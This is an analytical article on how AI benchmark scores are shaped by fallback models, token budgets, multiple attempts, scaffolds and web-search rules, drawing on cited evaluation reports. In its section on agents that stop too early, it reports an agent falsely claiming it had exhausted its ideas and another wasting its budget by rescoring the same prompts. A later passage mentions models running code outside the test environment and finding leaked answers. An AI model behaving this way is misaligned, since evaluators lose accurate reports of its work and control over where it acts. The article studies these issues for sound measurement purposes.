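| Access to the large model raises its score by 25 points. | Yes, if the other tools and the budget stay the same |
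| It can solve 65% of the tasks. | No, the pair can |
| It performs 93% as well as the large model. | No, alone it performs 57% as well |
| It knows when it needs help. | Not from these figures |

The last claim depends on which tasks led to a call. If the small model called the large model only on tasks it would fail, it would solve 40 tasks without a call, and the large model would have to solve 25 of the 50 it received for the pair to score 65%. If 25 of those 50 calls were instead on tasks the small model could have solved alone, it would solve only 15 without a call, and the large model would have to solve all 50 for the pair to reach the same score. In the second case, the small model calls the large model on 63% of the tasks it could do and only 42% of those it couldn't.

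If the large model were called on a random half of the tasks and answered them alone, the expected score would be 55%. The pair scored 10 points higher, which is evidence that the small model chose its calls well or that the two models worked well together. It doesn't show that the small model recognises its own limits, because in the second case the small model is worse than chance at recognising them and the score is the same. To test whether it recognises them, a tester needs the results on each task for the pair and for each model run alone.

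Published figures often leave out one of these runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Anthropic found Sonnet 5, with Fable 5 as its adviser, reached about 92% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost. Sonnet 5 called Fable 5 about once per task. Readers can't tell how much those calls improved the result without Sonnet 5's score on its own.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

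With a router, each answer comes from one model, so crediting the models only requires a record of which one answered. A router can outperform every model it uses if the models fail on different questions and it usually sends each question to a model that can answer it. Anthropic built the router in Claude Fable 5 for safety rather than performance. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, classifiers screened each request, and Anthropic's own apps sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API received a refusal unless they turned on this *fallback*.

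Because of the fallback, some published scores reflect the work of two models, and Opus 4.8's contribution varied by test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. It recorded them on 9% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers also counted the blocked questions in different ways. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted refusals as failures. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself from those where Opus 4.8 took over.

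| Test | What counted | Fable 5's score | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Answers from both models | 64.9 | First |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Answers from both models | 93.18% | Second |
| GPQA Diamond | Refusals as failures | 55.56% | 94th |
| Agents' Last Exam | Only tasks Fable 5 completed itself | 22.8% | Behind GPT-5.5, at 23.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | All tasks, with fallback | 22.0% | Behind GPT-5.5, at 24.0% |

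The gap on GPQA Diamond implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A reader who saw only the index could not tell how much the fallback mattered on science questions.

The higher GPQA score includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts blocked questions as ones Fable 5 couldn't answer, so neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. Leaving out the blocked questions doesn't solve the problem, because the classifiers didn't block questions at random.

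The share of blocked questions does set limits on what the model could have scored by itself. If *S* is the combined score and *b* is the share of questions that went to the other model, the tested model's own score on the full test lies in this range:

$$S - b \;\le\; S_{\text{own}} \;\le\; S + b$$

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, but the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered the 9% of questions that were blocked. Fable 5's own score would have been 44% if Opus 4.8 got every blocked question right and Fable 5 would have got them all wrong, and 62% if the reverse were true. It was probably well inside that range. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the blocked questions as on the whole exam, Fable 5 got about 54% of the other questions right.

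### Which score to report

The combined score is usually the right one for someone choosing a product. Customers of Anthropic's apps received answers from Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request, so a test with the fallback on measures the service they were paying for. The score that counts refusals as failures is more useful to a developer who left the fallback off.

The combined score is a poor guide to how much a new model has improved, or to what people could do with it if they got past its safeguards. Measuring either requires testing the same weights without the classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 came close to this, but Anthropic did not release it publicly, so independent testers could not run it. Counting refusals as failures would be especially misleading in a risk assessment, because a score of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond could make Fable 5 appear to lack scientific knowledge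 that it has but normally can't provide.

A small model that calls a larger one raises the opposite concern, because the combined score can exaggerate what the small model can do alone. Someone who runs Orchestrator-8B offline, for example, will not get its combined score of 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. The combined score is still relevant to what people can do with the small model if they also have access to GPT-5, but in that case removing access to GPT-5 might reduce the risk more than restricting the small model. Evaluators also choose between measuring the small model alone and measuring the combination when they decide whether to provide a larger model inside a closed test environment.

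Testers also need to report each model's share of the work in a useful unit, such as the share of tasks. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This figure can't be compared with the 8% of tasks reported for Fable 5, since a short answer from the fallback model can decide a whole task. It also can't be used as *b* in the formula above, which requires the share of tasks.

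## How scores rise with the budget inside a single run

Teams of agents and pairs of models often score higher partly because they use more tokens. A single agent can also raise its score just by working longer. The capability curve plots the score against the budget allowed, showing how much each increase in the budget adds.

Testers don't need a separate run for every point on the curve. They can give an agent a large budget on each task and record how many tokens it had used when it first reached a correct answer. The score at a smaller budget *B* is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point:

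$$S(B) = \frac{\text{runs that succeed within } B \text{ tokens}}{\text{all runs}}$$

A curve drawn this way can't fall, because a run still counts as a success if the agent later replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. The method also assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have worked the same way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in a review of capability metrics (2026) that a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, and recommends telling agents their budget in advance. An agent that knew it had few tokens might choose a quicker approach and do better than the curve predicts.

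### Steady growth and true plateaus

On many tests, each tenfold increase in the budget adds roughly the same number of points, *g*. Starting from a budget *B*₀, the score is

$$S(B) = S(B_0) + g\,\log_{10}\frac{B}{B_0}$$

The invented figures below compare an agent that gains 10 points with every tenfold increase and an agent that soon stops improving.

| Tokens allowed | Steady agent | Its gain per extra million tokens | Agent that plateaus |
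|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | – | 20% |
| 1 million | 30% | 11 points | 30% |
| 10 million | 40% | 1.1 points | 32% |
| 100 million | 50% | 0.11 points | 32% |

On an ordinary chart from zero to 100 million tokens, the steady agent reaches 30% in the first hundredth of the width, and then its curve seems to level off. On a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase has the same width, the curve is a straight line. The agent doesn't change during the run, but each 10-point gain takes ten times as many tokens as the one before.

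At a plateau, the gain from each tenfold increase in budget shrinks towards zero, so the curve is flat on both kinds of axis. The two agents in the table have the same scores up to 1 million tokens, so a test that stopped there would show no difference between them. Even a steadily rising curve must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points in tests of hacking skills that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. But many older models had levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a similar levelling off in METR's results from the time of GPT-5. As spending rose, the length of task each AI agent could complete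 eventually stopped growing, while people kept completing longer tasks for more money.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured capability curves on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's main study of the subject. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and used AISI's existing results from two cyber benchmarks.

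On the five main tests, every model used the same ReAct scaffold and had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the test. When the history exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only acknowledged the submission.

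AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. The improvement on mathematics and academic questions was about 22%, with a limit of 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam. AISI doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. If the 8% refers to the full suite of 71 tasks, it is about six tasks.

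The technical paper reports much smaller gains for software because it measures them from the highest budget that published evaluations usually allow. The last column below shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → largest tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
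|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. Their results support this much better for SWE-Bench Pro than for Terminal-Bench, where the budget rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving at the limit. The usual budget for Terminal-Bench is also approximate, because the researchers converted the benchmark's time limits to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens. Half of the tasks have a limit of 15 minutes or less, so the lower figure is probably closer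 to what most of them get. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and telling them their scores made little difference. The researchers suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, but that the scaffold or the grading could also have held scores down.

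Whether a curve counts as still rising can depend on very few runs. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it rises by less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs of each, two successes during that doubling would put a curve above the threshold. On FrontierMath, one would be enough. SWE-Bench Pro had the least consistent pattern of plateaus, perhaps because its curves were close to this threshold.

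A curve can also flatten because runs end early. The scaffold stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 94% of runs on FrontierMath and 98% on Humanity's Last Exam ended this way, most with millions of tokens left. A different scaffold might have led the models to try something else.

### Long tasks and feedback

AISI gives two reasons why some benchmarks reward a larger budget more than others. The first is that longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Token use rose roughly in line with human time. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI estimates that a week's work would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest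 tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

This relationship can also explain why a benchmark's curve is straight on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that need about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. Each tenfold increase in the budget then brings the same number of tasks within reach. If all tasks needed about 1 million tokens, the same agent's curve would rise steeply around that point and then flatten. The shape therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent.

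AISI's comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved. It therefore leaves out any task that needed more tokens than any run allowed, which could make the longest tasks seem to need fewer tokens than they do. AISI also warns that individual tasks vary a great deal around the trend.

The other reason is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work. Tools such as compilers provide that check, and a larger budget leaves more tokens for acting on the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, letting them answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when the scaffold marked which answers were wrong and 9.3 points when it didn't. The larger gain doesn't represent ordinary use, because the feedback came from the answer key.

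### How the budget changes a time horizon

A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI uses a rate of 80% for its cyber tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fitted a curve to each model's successes to find the task length at which the model's success rate drops to 80%.

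AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon at that limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It set a low limit to keep results comparable over time, and warned that this understated what the models could do.

AISI later recalculated the horizons with larger budgets. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. If tokens were the only obstacle and the tokens needed rose in proportion to human time, a 20-fold increase in the budget would have made the horizon 20 times as long. The frontier horizon grew only sevenfold, which suggests that the token limit was a large part, but not all,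 of what held the models back.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4 months at the lower budget, for example, a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.5 months. Over a year, the horizon would then grow about 28-fold instead of eightfold.

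The trend can steepen in this way only if newer models gain proportionally more from the extra tokens, which they can do without making better use of each token. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest budget that models can use productively has grown over time, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. A model that keeps improving up to 50 million tokens will gain more from that budget than one that stops improving at 5 million, even if both improve at the same rate up to 5 million.

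The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described the suite in its earlier post, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so 14 hours is longer than any task in it. AISI had also said that removing the 2.5-million-token limit made success rates too high to calculate a horizon. The 2-hour estimate is also hard to reconcile with the earlier results, in which Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the lower limit. That estimate may come from the fitted trend rather than from the best model's result.

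### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one long attempt or ten attempts of 1 million each. A long attempt gives the agent time to find and fix its mistakes, while separate attempts let it start fresh each time, so a bad decision can ruin only one of them. If an agent solves a task in 20% of short attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

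McFadyen and colleagues used their recorded runs to compare one attempt with ten attempts at the same total budget. They counted the ten attempts as successful if any was correct. The last column gives the total budget at which ten attempts overtook one.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
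| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

On software and mathematics tasks, splitting the budget across several attempts helps only once each attempt can be long, because an agent has to read code or run calculations before it can make progress. Splitting helps at much smaller budgets when a model can answer the question in a few thousand tokens.

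These scores also assume that someone can recognise the correct attempt, which is hard for exam questions without an answer key. Choosing an answer by a vote among the attempts would often score lower. Grading errors probably also inflate the HealthBench figure. Its grader, a small language model, often scored answers well above or below the level that two stronger models agreed on. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are about equally common in both directions. But counting a success if any of ten attempts scores high enough favours the upward errors.

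*Interaction scaling* means spending tokens on acting and reading the results. It can beat separate attempts when feedback is good. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks using several methods. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the best of several separate attempts solved 80.0% of the tasks, and a single agent that revised its code using feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the separate attempts solved 77.8% and the agent solved 93.3%. With 20,000 tokens, every method that used feedback solved at least 97.8%.

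Even with feedback, a single long attempt doesn't stay ahead of separate attempts forever. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 14 problems with no known best solution, such as making a program run faster. The agents could use up to 100 million tokens per session, and they could see their scores and keep improving. The study compared their progress with what separate attempts would achieve.

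That comparison has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose one system makes *n* independent attempts and another makes *m*, all with the same chance of producing the best result. The best attempt belongs to the first system with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), so its odds of winning are *n* to *m*. On the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, its lead is

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

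Separate attempts therefore gain exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several of the agents gained faster than this at first, but all gained more slowly at the largest budgets. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach, which then becomes harder and harder to abandon.

For one agent on a shape-packing puzzle, the gain fell below the 400-point rate at 38 million tokens. With a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points (winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short sessions by 355 (about 89%). Liu and colleagues say that their rule predicted three sessions, but the rule divides 100 by 38 and rounds down, which gives two. The result is still good evidence for using a moderate number of sessions on that puzzle, and a test on a second benchmark also favoured a moderate split.

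By contrast, top human contestants working on similar problems gained more from each doubling of the time they spent than from the one before, in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor because it includes only contestants who finished in the top 50, and those who stopped improving were less likely to get there.

METR (2026) also found that agents fell behind people at larger budgets in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated that agents beat people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from zero to $3,000 depending on the model. Part of the agents' apparent progress was luck, because training times vary and a record of the best result so far keeps every lucky measurement. When METR retested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the improvements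 disappeared.

### Agents that stop too early

A budget is an upper limit, and agents differ in how much of it they use and how well. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. An agent can submit its answer before using most of its budget, which makes the curve look flat beyond that point. Some of these losses come from poor *elicitation*, which means finding the prompts, tools and scaffold that bring out a model's best performance.

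In one set of experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 acted as an agent that had to improve a prompt a smaller model used to write poems. A hidden judge, also Opus 4.6, scored the poems according to preferences that the agent had to work out. The budget was the number of poems the judge would score. When researchers raised it, the agent requested more scores but used a smaller share of the budget.

The agent got better results, without requesting more scores, when the researchers told it that the judge's preferences were learnable, that near-perfect scores were possible, and that it should keep testing different ideas. Adding only the statement that near-perfect scores were possible raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.133 to 0.412, on a scale adjusted for each judge's difficulty. Some of this gain came from information about the task. An agent told that 4 out of 10 is far from the best possible score has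 a good reason to continue, but in ordinary work nobody may know what the best possible result is.

Pushing the agent to continue worked badly. When the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its budget left on average. When the scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of the budget, the agent used up the remainder by having the judge rescore the same prompts in large batches.

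Handoffs worked much better. Each time the agent submitted, the scaffold replaced it with a fresh copy that received the saved prompt, all the earlier results and a summary from its predecessor. Handoffs and the new instructions together roughly doubled the final score at every budget tested. Handoffs helped even when the agent was already using nearly all of the judge's scores. In that case, however, agents with handoffs wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens, so extra computation may explain much of the gain. Having a manager agent divide the budget among subagents did not improve the results.

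## Do the gains shrink from one model generation to the next?

In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones did. But in software engineering, AISI found that the best scaffolds once added a great deal to a model's score and later added less. The gain from tools on Humanity's Last Exam has also shrunk. Part of this shrinkage occurs because scores near the top of a benchmark's range have less room to rise. It is harder to tell how much of the rest comes from the models themselves.

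### The convergence on SWE-bench

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares SWE-bench results over time for the strongest model of the day in a simple ReAct scaffold with those for the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". In AISI's later tests, on models released up to October 2025, the gap shows signs of narrowing.

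AISI doesn't specify whether the 40% gain is relative or in percentage points. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists a score of 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in October 2024. If AISI's simple scaffold did about that well, a gain of 40 points would put the best agent at 89%, which no model in Kaliaperumal's series reached before 2026. A relative gain of 40% would put it at 69%. A relative gain is therefore more likely, but a 40-point gain is possible if the simple scaffold scored much lower, at around 20%.

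A 40% relative gain could not have lasted, because once the simple scaffold scores more than 71%, a gain that large would take the best agent past 100%. GPT-5 had reached 74.9% by August 2025. If scaffolds still added as much in log-odds as they do when they raise a score from 49% to 69%, they would raise 74.9% to about 87%, a relative gain of 16%. The gap would therefore have narrowed from 20 points to about 12 even if scaffolds had stayed just as useful, so only a gap well below 12 points would need another explanation.

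AISI suggests two possible causes. Scores may be nearing the benchmark's maximum, or outside developers may need time to build scaffolds for new models. It says that scaffolds may still be a key factor in progress. Historically, a new model in the simple scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent.

In Kaliaperumal's data, the odds of solving a task on SWE-bench Verified grew about 5.8-fold a year between October 2024 and July 2026. The rise from 49% to 69% in AISI's comparison of scaffolds multiplies the odds by 2.3, so the better scaffold was worth just under six months of progress at that rate. This estimate is rough, because the trend comes from 14 results in a mix of scaffolds and some of the progress came from better scaffolds. AISI's gap may also exaggerate the value of a typical scaffold, since it compares one simple scaffold with the best of many.

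### The series on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest series for tools comes from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. The table uses three of Anthropic's cards, which also list other developers' published scores, and adds xAI's 2025 results for Grok 4. The dates are when the scores were published, which for some models was months after release.

| Reported | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
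|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 0.61 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 0.50 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 0.28 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 0.53 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 0.33 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 0.44 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 0.33 |
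| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 0.25 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 0.29 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 0.18 |

The gain shrank within each family of models. It fell from 13.1 to 8.1 and then 7.0 points for Opus, from 7.9 to 5.5–6.0 and then 4.1 for Mythos, and from 12.3 to 10.8 for OpenAI's models. It also shrank in log-odds, so the smaller room for improvement near 100% can't explain all of the decline.

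Among Anthropic's models, the gain from tools seems to depend more on the score without tools than on the release date. Mythos Preview, released in April, and Opus 5, released in July, scored almost the same without tools (56.8% and 56.6%) and had similar gains (7.9 and 7.0 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than other models with similar scores without tools, which may be due to Google's search tools or settings.

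Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. With 2,500 questions, random variation between runs gives a single score a standard error of at most 1 point. Anthropic usually averages five runs, which would reduce this to 0.45 points. Comparing two models' tool gains involves four scores, which raises the standard error to at most 0.9 points, so the fall from 6.0 to 4.1 in the September card is probably real. If each score came from a single run, the standard error could be as high as 2 points, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

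The test conditions also changed. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview up to 3 million tokens when it had tools, and the scaffold compressed its history every 50,000 tokens. In June, Anthropic capped Mythos 5 at 1 million tokens and did not compress its history. Some of Mythos Preview's larger gain may therefore come from its larger budget.

The September scores may also mix two versions of the same model. Anthropic gives one figure for Fable and Mythos together but says it tested Fable 5.1, whose safeguards can send a question to an older model. That could explain why Fable 5 scored 1.2 points lower without tools in September than Mythos 5 did in June.

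An outside test shows how much such details can matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 with its fallback scored 53.3% in Artificial Analysis's test. That is 4.5 points below Anthropic's own score for the model without tools, and the gap is larger than Fable 5.1's gain from tools.

### A ceiling below 100%

Between April and September, the best score without tools rose by 4.1 points, but the best score with tools rose by only 0.3. The gain from tools therefore shrank among the top models almost entirely because models got better without tools. Something may be keeping scores with tools near 65%.

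One possibility is that some questions are flawed. A model can't reliably get credit for a question that is ambiguous or has the wrong reference answer, however good its tools are. Such flaws can be common in specialist benchmarks. When Anthropic had experts review CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics problems, the experts corrected the statements of 31 because of ambiguity, missing information or typos.

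Suppose that only a share *C* of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam can be answered correctly. If *S*₀ is the score without tools and *S*₁ the score with them, the net share of fixable failures that tools remove is

$$\frac{S_1 - S_0}{C - S_0}$$

The table compares the result if every question is answerable with the result if only 70% are.

| Model | Failures removed if *C* = 100% | Failures removed if *C* = 70% |
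|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18% | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 13% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 45% |

If every question is answerable, the share of failures that tools remove roughly halves from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1. If only 70% are answerable, that share hardly changes between those two models, and the models in between show no clear trend. The 70% ceiling is an assumption chosen to show how much a ceiling could matter. A model that scored well above 70% would rule it out.

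Three tests of image understanding provide a better-controlled comparison. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more tools than earlier models had received, so it retested the earlier models with the same tools and grader. The tools let a model crop images and run Python code on them.

| Test | Opus 4.6, without → with tools | Mythos Preview, without → with tools | Change in gain, points | Change in gain, log-odds |
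|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench FigQA (figures in biology papers) | 58.5% → 75.1% | 79.7% → 89.0% | 16.6 → 9.3 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 57.7% → 83.1% | 79.5% → 92.8% | 25.4 → 13.3 | 1.28 → 1.20 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts in research papers) | 61.5% → 78.9% | 86.1% → 93.2% | 17.4 → 7.1 | 0.85 → 0.79 |

The gain in points fell by about half on each test, but in log-odds it barely changed. On these tasks, the newer model benefited from tools about as much as the older one, given how little room it had left to improve. The CharXiv comparison is the least reliable of the three because the new grading method noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score.

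In the June card's CharXiv results, the log-odds gain does fall, from 0.77 for Opus 4.8 to 0.59 for Mythos 5. But the same card's scores for Mythos Preview, 86.2% and 92.5%, give a gain of 0.68, compared with 0.79 in April. Small changes in scores this high can move the gain by about as much as it differs between models.

### Skills that move into the model

Training may also have taught newer models to do what tools and scaffolds used to do for them. A scaffold that prompts a model to plan, check its work and try again adds little if the model already does this without it. AISI notes that reasoning models can now keep track of context and break down problems themselves. A model that has learned a fact in training also doesn't need to search for it.

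Training can also increase the gain from tools, because models get better at using them with practice. But on Humanity's Last Exam, recent progress has been mainly in scores without tools, which would be expected if models had learned more of the answers or become better at working them out.

A higher score without tools doesn't always mean that a model knows more. Anthropic found that when neither model could look anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. If it also guessed more often on Humanity's Last Exam, which counts only right answers, that would raise its score without tools and make the gain from tools look smaller.

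Memorised answers could have the same effect, because later models may have seen more leaked answers in their training data. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly with no tools and no reasoning mode. Some of its longer replies showed real deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy of its shorter replies a better upper limit on memorisation.

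Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, suggest how a model might gain the advantage that a scaffold once provided. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, some systems with extra software may already have passed the test, but the official scores are for models alone. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8%. It was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, so Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles.

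Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of one conventional Witness game before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. If training caused the jump on ARC-AGI-3, a scaffold might add less on that benchmark but remain just as useful on puzzles the training did not cover.

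### Scaffolds that lag behind new models

A developer can run a new model in a simple scaffold on the day it comes out. A specialised scaffold takes longer to build, and one designed for the previous model may have prompts and workarounds that the new model doesn't need. The measured gap between simple and specialised scaffolds could then narrow after each release and widen again as developers update the specialised ones. Tests run soon after a release would miss the later widening.

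AISI considers this a possible cause of the convergence on SWE-bench. Checking it would require retesting the same model in newer scaffolds several months later. Comparing successive models at their release dates can't show whether a scaffold is no longer useful or is out of date.

GPT-5.5 scored about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two different scaffolds. In Anthropic's June card, it scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 83% in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The benchmark's maintainers measured 81% in mini-SWE-agent with the same model settings, so the difference between testers was larger than the difference between scaffolds. This suggests that a simple scaffold was enough for GPT-5.5 on these tasks. It doesn't show that the gains from better scaffolds shrank between generations, which would require the same comparison for an older model.

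The gap between scores in different scaffolds can also shrink without any change in the models, when benchmark designers remove problems that affect some scaffolds more than others. When Anthropic tested Terminal-Bench 2.1 at a high effort setting, the Terminus-2 scaffold ran out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent because of how it waited for commands to finish. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has longer time limits and gives some tasks more memory and processing power. Anthropic found that these changes made the choice of scaffold matter less.

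### Stricter search rules

A model with web search can find a benchmark's published answers as well as useful evidence. Testers try to keep it from finding the answers by blocking certain sites. A stricter blocklist would lower the score with tools but not the score without them, so the measured gain from tools would shrink.

Anthropic used a blocklist for all three models it tested as new releases, had another model check their transcripts for leaked answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. By September, the list had 73 entries, including copies of the data-sharing site Hugging Face, web archives, a translation service and GitHub's search page. Blocking these sites can also keep a model from legitimate sources, since a web archive may hold a page that a researcher would use.

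Anthropic changed other rules in September. It restricted the model to opening web addresses that had already appeared in its conversation, such as those in search results. With the older, unrestricted tool, a model could send its own code through public web services and run it outside the test environment. Anthropic also switched the transcript check from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, and the newer model may have caught more leaks.

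These changes probably explain only a small part of the trend. The gain for Mythos 5 was 5.5 points in June, and the combined figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in September was 6.0. The new rules don't seem to have reduced the gain much, if Anthropic used them for the September figure, but the possible use of a fallback model makes the comparison less certain.

The gain fell by 3.8 points from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1. If leaked answers added those 3.8 points to Mythos Preview's score with tools, it would have scored 60.9% without them and missed the other 39.1% of the questions. A leaked answer raises the score only on a question the model would otherwise have missed. So if leaks were equally likely on every question, Mythos Preview would have had to find leaked answers to about 10% of all the questions (3.8/39.1), despite the blocklist and the transcript check. That rate seems unlikely,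 though a smaller number of leaks could have contributed.

### Gains that have not shrunk

Tools still greatly improve scores on tasks that depend on finding information. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with web search and other tools, 63 percentage points above its score with neither tools nor reasoning. The lack of reasoning may account for part of that gap, but even a more capable model could not reliably answer obscure questions about facts it had never learned without tools to look them up.

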